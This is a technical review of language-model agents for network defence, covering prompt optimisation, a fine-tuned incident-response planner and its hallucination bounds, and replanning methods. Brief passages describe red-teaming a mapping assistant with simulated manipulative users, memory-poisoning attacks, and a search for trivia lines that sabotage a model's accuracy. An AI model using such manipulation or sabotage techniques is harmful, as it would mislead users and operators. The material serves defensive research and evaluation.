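|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GRPO, reinforcement learning on the weights | 48.91 | Not tested |

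GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark, while GEPA used at most about 7,000. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GRPO beat GEPA, and MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 27.33 to 20.00.

### Evidence from infrastructure code and a mapping assistant

The clearest test near network security concerns cloud configuration. Terraform is a tool that sets up servers, databases and access rights from a text file. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) had models write such files for 186 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Three automatic checks tested whether Terraform accepted each file's settings, whether it could make a working plan from the file, and whether the result met a written policy for the task. These checks produce the kind of error messages that GEPA can use.

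Jouini applied GEPA to an agent that ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and could look up documentation. GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompt. After 80 rollouts, the number of tasks passing all three checks rose from 85 (45.7 per cent) to 99 (53.2 per cent). With the new prompt, the agent solved 24 tasks it had previously failed and failed 10 it had previously solved (p = 0.026). A three-word instruction grew to more than 40 lines, including rules such as the permitted password length for one kind of database user.

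Most of the gain came from files that Terraform had previously rejected as invalid. Policy failures fell only from 21 to 19, and the pass rate on identity and access management tasks, the part of the benchmark closest to security, stayed at 24 per cent. GEPA had written a rule for the database service DynamoDB and another for the Lightsail service, but the pass rate rose from 35 to 55 per cent on DynamoDB tasks and fell from 60 to 47 per cent on Lightsail tasks.

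The gain on new tasks may be smaller than 7.5 points. GEPA used 124 training tasks and 20 development tasks, and Jouini describes no tasks other than the 186 in the final score, so the agent was probably scored partly on tasks that had shaped its prompt. Each result also comes from a single run. A simpler method, letting the original agent read the error messages and retry up to three times, did better, with a pass rate of 62.9 per cent. However, it raised the average time per task from 36 to 203 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the optimised prompt. A network defender often can't retry, because a wrong response has already taken effect.

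Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, used DSPy to make a commercial mapping assistant harder to manipulate. The assistant uses several agents to help customers find satellite images. BootstrapFewShot, one of DSPy's simpler optimisers, added worked examples of attacks to the prompts. A second language model then played eight kinds of troublesome user, with up to three messages per conversation, and a third judged whether the second had succeeded. For each kind of user, the researchers ran 100 conversations with the old prompts and 100 with the new.

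Optimisation had the largest effect on attempts to draw the assistant off its subject, for example by asking it for recipes. These succeeded 77 per cent of the time before optimisation and 66 per cent after, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. In the other seven tests, the success rate changed by two points or less, and sometimes it rose. Attempts to extract passwords and internal addresses failed every time with both the original and optimised prompts. Optimisation helped more when the prompt was deliberately weakened by deleting its explicit prohibitions. Off-topic requests then succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, and adding the examples reduced this to 60 per cent.

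This kind of hardening matters for network defence because it protects the agent from manipulation by attackers, who can write text that ends up in its logs. It doesn't teach the agent which host to isolate.

### Triage, investigation and response

No published work appears to have tested automatic prompt optimisation on an agent that acts to defend a network, even in a simulator. The closest case is the prompt for CAGE Challenge 2 that Tholl and colleagues refined by hand, though a program could have done the refining.

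In alert triage, where an agent decides whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst, recent gains have come from changes other than automatic prompt optimisation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, and each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts caused by an attack. Their own design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, missed 3.1 per cent with the same underlying model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used one fixed triage prompt for all its models, including the fine-tuned ones.

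Tsegai and colleagues also found that reflection can make verdicts worse. When an agent reviewed its own verdicts in the same conversation, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. GEPA's reflection has an outside check on whether the first attempt failed, which an agent reconsidering a live alert lacks.

The software company Elastic comes closest to automatic prompt optimisation in practice. It runs 14 agents in its own security operations and reports that a five-step routine, which includes revising their instructions with an AI assistant, cut model calls from as many as 19 per run to between 7 and 9. The verdicts were already correct, so the aim was to save money. In a separate project, Elastic raised the share of correct triage verdicts from 60 to 92 per cent without changing the model. It did so by giving the agents information that better wording could not have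 supplied: the investigation guide for each detection rule, data on how risky each user was, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases over the previous 30 days. Interest in automatic search is also growing. *Prompt Engineering for Security Agents*, published by the security firm SpecterOps in June 2026, describes how to refine an agent's instruction file with GEPA.

### What the score rewards

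An optimiser improves whatever its metric measures, so the choice of metric determines how the resulting agent behaves. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to detect faulty code. With the starting prompt, the model caught every faulty sample, but only 58.4 per cent of the samples it flagged were faulty. Optimising the prompt for overall accuracy raised that figure to 75.5 per cent, but the model then caught only 94.6 per cent of the faulty samples. In triage, the same change would mean fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

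A language model can act as the judge where no simple metric exists, but it makes mistakes. Lemos and colleagues gave one a reference solution to help it grade code, but had to remove the reference because the model gave zero to correct answers that differed from it. The same problem could arise in incident response, since two defenders can take different steps and both recover the network.

The CAGE 4 reward would be a poor target because it penalises Restore, so an optimiser could raise the score by adding a rule against restoring machines. The learned rules would also put back much of the information about the reward that Castro and colleagues deliberately left out of their prompt. Tholl and colleagues tuned their prompt on the CAGE 2 reward, and they acknowledge that it may not fully capture good defence either. However, they kept the simulator's hidden information and the attacker's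 methods out of the prompt. They also used the same prompt structure for their nine other networks, though these ran in the same simulator against a similar attacker.

Agrawal and colleagues partly address each of these problems. Experts can attach written explanations to the training tasks, so that the optimiser receives the reason a response was wrong as well as its score. A separate development set guards against memorised answers, and the team found that GEPA's instructions lost less performance between development and test tasks than prompts from earlier methods did. Neither measure corrects a metric that rewards the wrong thing. To show how much harm a search can do, the team reversed the score and had GEPA look for harmful additions to a prompt. It found a few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition mathematics from 76 to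 10 per cent.

Running time and noise would also be obstacles in CAGE 4. Eighty episodes would be enough for a search the size of Jouini's, but running them one after another would take about 52 hours, judging by the GPT-4o-mini team's running time. Scores also vary by hundreds of points from luck alone, so GEPA would often keep a worse prompt and discard a better one.

### New models and longer prompts

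An organisation that replaces its model may have to repeat the prompt search, though the evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Lemos and colleagues optimised the prompt of an agent that chooses which other agent should speak next. Its accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.5 per cent, which is one more correct choice in 21 test conversations, but the new prompt did not help a cheaper model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used GEPA to write a defence against attacks that plant false memories in agents, and its results differed widely between GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, even though Kimi-K2.5 was one of the models used in the search.

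A prompt can also perform worse when moved into other software. Lemos and colleagues copied an optimised instruction for writing code from DSPy into an existing agent, and the agent's accuracy rose from 87.5 to 90 per cent. When they also copied DSPy's full prompt format, accuracy fell to 83 per cent.

Optimised prompts tend to be longer than the ones they replace, and Castro and colleagues warn that every extra line uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Five agents that receive the full instructions at each of 500 steps make 2,500 calls, so another 1,000 tokens of instructions would add 2.5 million tokens to each episode. GEPA's prompts, however, are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which are full of examples. In Jouini's test, the 40-line prompt added about four seconds to a 36-second task.

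Instructions also can't make up for everything a model doesn't know. Of the 87 Terraform tasks that still failed after GEPA, 20 failed because the model had invented settings. DSPy's *Optimizers* guide recommends instruction search when the wording is at fault and fine-tuning when the model itself is the limit.

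## A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for incident response

Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for incident response and presented the result at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. Their program takes logs, a description of the network and a summary of the incident, and writes a two- to three-page response plan for a security operator. It combines the fine-tuned model with a lookup of current threat information and lookahead planning. The model is fine-tuned once, in advance, while the lookup and planning run for every incident.

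### From 500 examples to 68,000

The training data began with real attacks on an artificial network. The team built 64 hosts as containers (isolated programs that behave like separate machines) and joined them with virtual links. The network included 25 switches, 16 computing nodes and 8 honeypots, which are decoys meant only to attract attackers. Scripts scanned the network, guessed passwords, and exploited known flaws such as Shellshock from 2014 and SambaCry from 2017. Snort, an intrusion detection program, recorded alerts during each attack.

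The team wrote 500 pairs of instructions and answers from these recordings. Some instructions ask for the next response action, and others ask which of the six stages of recovery are complete. According to the August 2025 preprint, Hammar and colleagues selected the answers by hand, using what they knew about each incident. They had some confidence in these choices because they had launched the attacks themselves.

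Five hundred pairs are too few for effective fine-tuning, so the team showed them to two large commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and had the models write more examples with the same structure but different systems and attacks. This brought the total to 68,000, more than 99 per cent of them synthetic. Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* misleadingly calls the examples historical incidents. The paper describes no manual check of the synthetic answers, and any mistakes in them would have become training data.

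The examples cover some parts of an attack much more often than others. Initial access appears in 13,490 incidents and data theft in 10,054, while "impact", the category for direct damage such as encrypting files, appears in 2,648.

### Training the model

The team started from DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open model. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss,

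L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₖ ln p_θ(yᵢ,ₖ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₖ₋₁)

where B is the number of examples in a batch, xᵢ is the i-th incident with its instruction, yᵢ,ₖ is the k-th token of the reference answer, and θ stands for the model's weights. The probability p_θ is the one that the model gives to the correct next token after reading the incident and the answer so far. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02.

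The loss depends on the exact words of the reference answer. If the reference begins with "Disconnect" and the model assigns a higher probability to "Unplug", the loss rises even though the two instructions mean the same thing. Training on this loss therefore teaches the model the reference's wording as well as its content.

Adjusting all 14 billion weights would take a lot of memory, so the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the correction is the product of a 5,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 5,000 matrix, which means training 640,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The team also stored the weights at a reduced precision of 4 bits each. Training made two passes through the data on four Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards, and the published loss curves cover about 13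 hours.

### What the held-out incidents measure

Hammar and colleagues tested the model on 500 incidents kept out of training and scored its answers in two ways. Accuracy is the share of actions that match the reference action. The F1 score measures only whether the action is of the right type. The types are the six stages of recovery, and one action can belong to several. The score combines precision P (the share of predicted types that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct types that the model predicts) as 2PR / (P + R).

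They also tested the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer:

| Model | F1 for type of action | Accuracy of action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Original, with written reasoning | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned, with written reasoning | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In most cases, the original model could already identify whether it was time to contain the attack, preserve evidence or restore services. The team concludes that fine-tuning mainly trained it to match the style of the answers in the training data.

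An operator may need some of what counts as style, such as specific detail. For example, one of the finished model's actions is to copy the disk and memory of a particular machine, identified by its address, and export three kinds of log to storage that nobody can overwrite. A model that only advised preserving the evidence would get the type of action right but fail on accuracy, and its advice would be much less useful. But a model that gave equally precise advice in other words might fail too. The paper does not specify how close an answer had to be to count as a match, so the jump from 0.16 to 0.89 could be any mixture of better wording, more detail and better decisions.

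The held-out incidents come from the same 68,000 as the training data. If the team drew them at random, only about four of the 500 would be from the testbed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3 would have written the rest. In that case, a score of 0.89 means that the small model has learned to answer as those two models did when they wrote the data. This shows that 14 billion parameters are enough to learn the task in that form, but not that the actions would work, because nobody carried them out on a network. The score is also weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar incidents, since the held-out and training examples come from the same 500 originals and some held-out examples may be close variants of training examples.

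### Looking up current threats

A fine-tuned model has no information about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training. The program therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. It searches the logs for indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and vulnerability identifiers. It then looks these up in the Open Threat Exchange, a public database of threat reports, and appends the results to the logs.

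The team's example is CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. A model whose training data ends in 2020, before this identifier existed, can only suggest isolating the host, but it can recommend the specific fixes for the flaw when the retrieved description is in its prompt.

Hammar told Help Net Security that running the model locally avoids sending sensitive logs to an outside language-model provider. The lookup still sends individual indicators to an outside service, though these reveal far less than complete logs.

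### Planning with simulated recoveries

The planner tries to reach full recovery in the least time. It keeps track of progress with the six values described earlier, which together form the recovery state:

s = (containment, assessment, preservation, eviction, hardening, restoration)

All six values start at 0, and recovery is complete when they all reach 1. The conference paper also allows fractions, so blocking some of the suspicious traffic could count as partial containment. But in the published prompt, each stage is either true or false.

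Each action a has a cost c(s, a), the time it takes in state s. The recovery time T is the sum of these costs. In the paper's worked example, an organisation has estimated the times from earlier incidents and exercises:

| Action | Main work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and contain | Automated commands | 1 |
| Preserve evidence | Copying disks | 120 |
| Evict and harden | System scans and changes to settings | 25 |
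| Restore | Restarting services and checking users' access | 5 |

T = 1 + 120 + 25 + 5 = 151 minutes

An action whose steps can run in parallel is counted as taking as long as its longest step, so isolating hosts for two hours while analysing logs for three counts as three hours. The team applies the same idea to the WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Different people worked on containment (about 8 hours), patching (about 5 days) and full restoration (about a week) at the same time, so recovery took about a week instead of nearly two.

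One weakness of using a plain sum as a defender's goal is that it ignores the order of the actions. If the costs stay the same, an organisation that contains the attack last still recovers in 151 minutes, although the attacker has had two and a half hours to spread. The planner's prompt makes up for this by listing an ideal order that begins with containment. The team also notes that an organisation can add other costs, such as lost service, to the sum.

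Planning one action takes five steps:

1. The model proposes N candidate actions for the current state.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts the state that would follow.
3. From there, the model proposes another action, predicts the next state, and continues until it predicts full recovery. The program repeats this simulation M times for each candidate.
4. The program averages the M simulated recovery times for each candidate and picks the candidate with the lowest average.
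5. The model predicts the state after the chosen action, and the program starts again from that state.

The average in step 4 estimates

Q̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a, I) J̃(s′)

Here I is the information about the incident, p is the probability the model assigns to each next state s′, and J̃(s′) is the model's estimate of the recovery time remaining from that state. The sum runs over all possible next states. In the team's example, three candidates have predicted recovery times of 4, 3 and 3. The program treats the candidate with 4 as a likely hallucination and chooses one of the other two.

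The same language model proposes the actions and predicts their effects. If it is wrong about what a command does, it may both suggest the command and predict that it will remove the malware. Lookahead can catch a bad action when the simulation reveals its weakness, but not when the prediction contains the same error.

The program also writes the entire plan from the original logs, using predicted states instead of observed ones. If the first action fails on the real network, the rest of the plan doesn't account for the failure. Later systems address this weakness in different ways. Gao and colleagues replan after new alerts, while *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) proposes trying uncertain actions on a digital twin.

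### Hallucinated actions and how lookahead removes them

Hammar and colleagues express their definition of a hallucinated action as a formula. Let J(s) be the expected time to full recovery from state s, if the defender follows the model's actions. An action a is hallucinated if

J(s) − E[ J(s′) | a, s, I ] = 0

for every state s short of full recovery. The symbol E stands for the average over the states s′ that could follow. In words, the expected time still needed is the same after the action as before it. Patching a flaw that the server does not have would be an example.

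Taken literally, the definition leaves out actions that lengthen the recovery, such as shutting down an unrelated server, because the difference is then negative instead of zero. The three researchers fixed this in their follow-up paper by also counting such actions as hallucinated.

No one can calculate J exactly during an incident, since it depends on what the attacker does. The planner therefore uses the model's own estimate, J̃. Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will still choose a useful action, if there is one among the candidates, when

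δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the smallest amount by which any useful action reduces the expected time still needed.
- η limits the model's error in predicting the next state. For any state and action, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs and add them up. The total must never exceed η. It lies between 0 for perfect predictions and 2 for completely wrong ones.
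- ‖J‖ is the largest true expected recovery time from any state.
- ‖J̃‖ is the largest recovery time that the model estimates from any state.

The proof compares two errors with one gap. It treats each action as taking one unit of time and first shows that the model's estimate of the time still needed is wrong by at most η‖J̃‖‖J‖. Small errors in each predicted step build up over the whole simulated recovery, which is why the limit grows with the length of the recovery. Predicting the effect of the candidate itself adds at most η‖J‖. The estimate for any candidate is therefore wrong by no more than

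Δ = η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

In the worst case, the estimate for a useful action is too high by Δ and the estimate for a hallucinated action is too low by Δ. The useful action still has the better estimate if its true advantage, which is at least δ, is larger than 2Δ.

Real predictions are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose that both norms are 10 and δ is 1. Then η must be below

1 / (2 × 10 × 11) = 1/220 ≈ 0.0045

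If an action always stops an attack from spreading, the model would have to give that outcome a probability of at least 99.8 per cent, and it would need similar precision for every other state and action. A model that gave the right outcome a probability of 95 per cent would have an η of 0.1, about 22 times the limit. Shorter recoveries raise the limit, but only to about 0.017 even when both norms are 5. In most cases δ cannot be much larger than 1, because it describes the least effective of the useful actions, and when each action takes one unit of time, the expected time remaining falls by an average of one unit per action.

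The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lookahead can work well without meeting it. A useful action often has an advantage much larger than δ, and errors in the estimates may partly cancel. The team gives a procedure for estimating δ and η from past incidents with known outcomes but reports no values for its own model.

The proof also assumes that M is large enough for the simulated average to equal the expected value (the experiments used M = 3), and that both recovery times are finite. The second assumption fails if a defender can do something irreversible, such as wiping the only disk with the evidence on it. The preservation stage can then never be completed, so the expected time to full recovery is infinite.

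### When all the candidates are hallucinated

Lookahead can't find a useful action if the model hasn't proposed one. If each candidate is hallucinated with probability h, independently of the others, the probability that all N are hallucinated is hᴺ. Nobody knows h in advance, so the team samples L actions from the model, checks each one, and uses the share of hallucinated actions, h̄, as an estimate. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading this estimate can be:

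P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

where ε is a margin that the user chooses. With 30 samples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin has to be about 0.28. Suppose that 6 of the 30 sampled actions are hallucinated. Then h̄ is 0.2, and h is below 0.48 with 99 per cent confidence. The probability that all the candidates are hallucinated is at most

- 0.48³ ≈ 11 per cent with three candidates
- 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5 per cent with five candidates

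More candidates therefore reduce the risk quickly but lengthen planning time. This is why the paper claims that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired. However, the limit applies to a single action. If the steps are independent and the limit is 11 per cent per action, a five-action plan could have up to a 44 per cent chance of containing at least one step where every candidate was hallucinated.

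Treating the candidates as independent is a strong assumption, because they all come from the same model reading the same logs. If the model misunderstands the incident, which is when an operator most needs protection, they may all be wrong together. If a model hallucinated every action in one incident out of five and none in the others, its average rate would be 0.2, and the formula would put the chance of three bad candidates at 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The true chance would be 20 per cent, however many candidates the model proposed.

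The team measured the hallucination rate on 30 actions from the test incidents, with one to four candidates, and it always stayed below the theoretical limit. In the preprint, Hammar and colleagues observed that the rate fell roughly linearly as they added candidates, whereas the limit falls exponentially. They took this as a sign that the conditions for filtering were "not fully satisfied", which they attributed to using only three simulations per candidate. The conference paper omits that remark and adds a test with ten simulations, which lowered the rate.

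### Results on published incidents

For the main test, Hammar and colleagues took 25 incidents from four public datasets and added five false alarms. All the attacks were real but took place in controlled experiments. The team compared its model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest models at the time of the test in 2025.

The recovery times in this test are not in minutes. The team compared each plan with a reference plan and gave every action one unit of time, or two if it included superfluous steps. Their reference plan for the ransomware case described earlier has six actions, so the best possible score there is 6. The table shows the average of five runs, and lower numbers are better:

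| Dataset | Fine-tuned model with planning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 (malware and ransomware) | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 (web attacks and denial of service) | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 (attacks in several stages) | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 (exploits of known flaws) | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
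| Average recovery time | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |
| Failed recoveries, per cent | 3.00 | 3.30 | 4.21 | 4.48 |

The paper's headline figure, a recovery time up to 22 per cent shorter, comes from the comparison with o3. Recovery time was 17 per cent shorter than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models. Variation between runs is too small to explain that difference, but the advantage differed between datasets. On CIC-IDS-2017, the four systems had almost the same recovery time, with o3 slightly ahead. The program's rate of failure to recover the network was nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so its main benefit was fewer wasted steps.

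The program's lead was largest on CSLE-IDS-2024, where its recovery time was 35 per cent below the average of the three large models. Hammar and a colleague had produced that dataset earlier, and all three flaws the paper names in it were also exploited in attacks on the training testbed. The program may have done well there partly because the incidents were familiar. Familiarity doesn't fully explain its results, because the program also clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the CTU incidents, which came from an unrelated group and a network of Windows XP servers.

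Even the best plans contained a lot of unnecessary work. The paper reports "ineffective actions" as a percentage, 8.4 for the fine-tuned program and between 11.1 and 12.3 for the large models. But in every row of results for these four systems, this number is about 5 lower than the recovery time. That would make sense if the column counted wasted units of time on top of about five useful actions. If so, more than 60 per cent of the program's average recovery time was wasted, and the reported percentage greatly understates the waste.

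The paper also does not say whether a person or a program decided which steps to score as superfluous. Comparison with reference plans might favour a model that has learned to write in the same style, but the team does not say whether wording affected the score. The scoring counts every action equally, so copying a disk for two hours counts as much as blocking an address in seconds. The paper does not report results for the five false alarms separately, although responding to a false alarm can take down a healthy service. Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 to judge actions in their successor system, call for more realistic estimates of how long actions take and a more thorough assessment.

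Hammar and colleagues also compared the program with PPO on two simulated intrusions, one of which was CAGE Challenge 2 without its decoys. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates, but the program wasted fewer actions in the CAGE simulation. The team scored recovery instead of using the challenge's own reward, so these results cannot be compared with the scores of earlier CAGE entries.

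### How much each part contributes

The team then removed one part of the program at a time and repeated the test:

| Version | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete program | 13.46 | 3.00 |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 4.13 |
| Without lookahead planning | 20.87 | 7.75 |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.64 |

Without planning, the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model did worse than all three much larger models, two of which had written most of its training data. It outperformed them only when lookahead was added. Hammar and colleagues give no result for a large model with the same planning procedure, so the test does not show whether a small specialised model is better than a large general one when both can plan.

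Planning without fine-tuning did worst. This is surprising if fine-tuning mostly taught style, since a change of style shouldn't halve the recovery time. Fine-tuning likely helped in part because the training data also included questions about the state of the recovery. Lookahead relies on the model's answers to such questions, and a model that judges progress badly will choose the wrong candidate or end a simulation too early. The held-out test measured only the actions, so it would have missed this benefit. Some of the gain might also come from matching the reference plans more closely, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

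Retrieval made the smallest difference, about 8 per cent. The test may understate its value, because retrieval is most useful for new flaws and many of the attacks exploit flaws, such as Shellshock, that were public years before the model was trained.

### The time planning takes

With three candidates and three simulations of each, the program runs nine simulated recoveries before every action. If each simulation takes five actions to reach full recovery, the nine together require about 80 calls to the model.

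On the team's graphics cards, this took up to several hundred seconds per action when the program evaluated one to four candidates in sequence, and the time grew in proportion to the number of candidates. When several cards evaluated the candidates in parallel, the time stayed nearly constant. Gao and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan with a similar planner on a single newer card.

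The reported recovery times exclude this delay. In the worked example, it would add little to the 151-minute total, most of which is spent copying disks. But it would postpone containment, which is the most urgent step and takes only one minute. An operator could avoid this by isolating the affected machine immediately and using the planner for the remaining steps.

The team says the language model's main advantage over PPO is that it needs no training for each incident, whereas PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes. Planning can take about as long, so this saves little time. The greater advantage is that the language model doesn't need a simulator of the incident, which an organisation under attack rarely has.

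### Hammar on autonomous response

Hammar and colleagues designed the program to support operators' decisions, and they compare it with the playbooks operators already use. These playbooks can run to more than 40 pages and contain much general advice, while the program's plans refer to the machines and alerts in the incident. The researchers maintain that critical decisions still need human oversight, because many incidents are complex and the method reduces hallucinations without eliminating them. They say the main next step is to test the program with working security operators.

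In the interview with Help Net Security, Hammar described an operator who receives an alert at two in the morning and has to find the cause quickly. The program would interpret the logs and suggest actions, which the operator should check against the evidence before using them. Hammar expected less benefit when speed is unimportant, and thought the method might help with highly novel attacks only in the early stages of the response. Hammar also said that "completely autonomous incident response in the next few years is unrealistic" because networks, attacks, security environments and regulations differ between organisations.

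## Replanning during an incident and testing responses on a copy of the network

The lookahead planner uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict their effects, so the same error can affect both steps. Running more simulations doesn't help if they all start from the same false assumption.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked language models trivia and science questions and drew 15 further answers to each one. They called an error self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement between answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent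 ones. Different models seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error.

These were general-knowledge questions, so the exact rates may not apply to incident response. The results still suggest that a planner needs evidence from outside its own model. Researchers have tried getting this evidence from new alerts, feedback on doubtful actions, and tests on a digital twin.

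### Revising the guess about the attacker

The agent that Gao and colleagues published in February 2026 checks its understanding of the attack against the alerts that arrive. It describes the attack by its tactics, which are broad aims such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent reads the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics from a list of plausible ones.
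2. It estimates which of the six stages of recovery are complete.
3. It proposes three actions.
4. For each action, it predicts the next recovery state and the next alerts, then simulates three complete recoveries and averages their length.
5. It carries out the action with the shortest average recovery.
6. It compares the new alerts with the predicted ones. If they differ a lot, GPT-5.2 receives both and picks more likely tactics from the list.
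7. The agent plans its next action with the revised guess.

To make the comparison manageable, the agent predicts only the type and priority of each alert, such as a network Trojan with priority 1. It also tests its first guess against the existing log. If it expects four kinds of alert from a tactic and three appear in the log, the guess has a precision of 0.75 and passes a threshold of 0.6, but if only two appear, the precision is 0.5 and the guess fails. If every tactic fails, the agent revises its guess before planning.

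The fine-tuned model tracked recovery well, getting all six stages right in 98 per cent of 17,600 test examples. Its alert predictions were less accurate, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most common combinations of attack tactics and 0.57 for normal activity. Gao and colleagues explain that alerts during normal activity are false alarms and follow no pattern. False alarms from ordinary users' activity could therefore make a correct guess look wrong and set off a needless revision.

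On recorded incidents from four public datasets, the agent recovered up to 23 per cent faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with a similar failure rate. The scoring counted actions instead of minutes, as in the lookahead planner's test, but here GPT-5.2 determined which actions were superfluous. A plan that never reached full recovery scored 20. GPT-5.2 also helped to revise the agent's guesses, so it was assessing actions it had influenced.

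Removing the revision step made less difference than removing fine-tuning or lookahead. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because most of the test plans had only about five actions, which left little time for an early mistake to matter. Another reason may be that the test used recordings, since a log from 2017 gains no new alerts when a firewall rule fails to stop the attacker. The test could measure whether the agent's guess fitted the existing log, but not how well the agent recovers from a failed response, which is the main reason to replan.

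### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Hammar and colleagues published a different safeguard in the same month. Their second planner can decline to act. The model proposes N actions and predicts the time Tᵢ that recovery will still need after each one. The program then calculates how consistent these predictions are:

λ = exp( −(β/N) Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)² )

Here T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. The planner abstains if the score is at or below a threshold γ. Otherwise it takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery. The experiments used N = 3, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9.

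This threshold is very strict. In the paper's own example of similar predictions, the model expects recovery to take another 10 units of time after isolating a database server, 12 after blocking an address and 11 after updating the firewall rules. The score is

λ = exp( −0.9 × (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ) ≈ 0.55

so with the experimental threshold the planner would abstain. Predictions of 4, 3 and 3 score 0.82 and also fail, although the earlier lookahead planner would simply have dropped the first action. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three must be equal to pass, and the planner then chooses between them at random.

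When the planner abstains, it seeks outside feedback on the action it would have chosen, for instance by running the action in a digital twin or asking an expert. The program adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes three new actions. This is in-context learning, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. The cycle continues until the predictions agree or someone stops it.

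Hammar and colleagues chose the threshold from data. They prompted the model with example incidents and collected 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action, checking the actions by hand. To limit the risk to κ, the threshold must be at least as high as the scores of

⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

of the n sets, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, that is 96 sets. If a new hallucinated set comes independently from the same distribution, it then has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting past the check.

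Even with this guarantee, the chance that an accepted action is hallucinated can be above or below 5 per cent. Suppose 20 of 100 sets would lead to a hallucinated action. About one of those 20 passes, and if 40 of the 80 good sets also pass, one accepted action in 41 is hallucinated. In a harder incident with 80 bad sets and 20 good ones, if four bad sets and five good ones pass, the guarantee still holds but nearly half the accepted actions are hallucinated.

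The guarantee allows for self-consistent errors, provided that they are as common in the calibration data as in later incidents. They seem to have been rare in the calibration data, since at most four of the 100 hallucinated sets can have scored above 0.9. An unfamiliar attack that misleads the model in the same way every time would break the assumption that such errors are no more common in later incidents.

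A second result concerns the learning from feedback. Regret is the total time lost by trying inferior actions instead of the best one. Hammar and colleagues prove that after K rounds of feedback it is at most

C √(|A| K ln K)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. This grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model picks each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. It also assumes that feedback is a number that is right on average. The paper adopts the first assumption for the sake of the analysis, and the experiments used written explanations instead of numbers. In practice, regret levelled off after about eight rounds.

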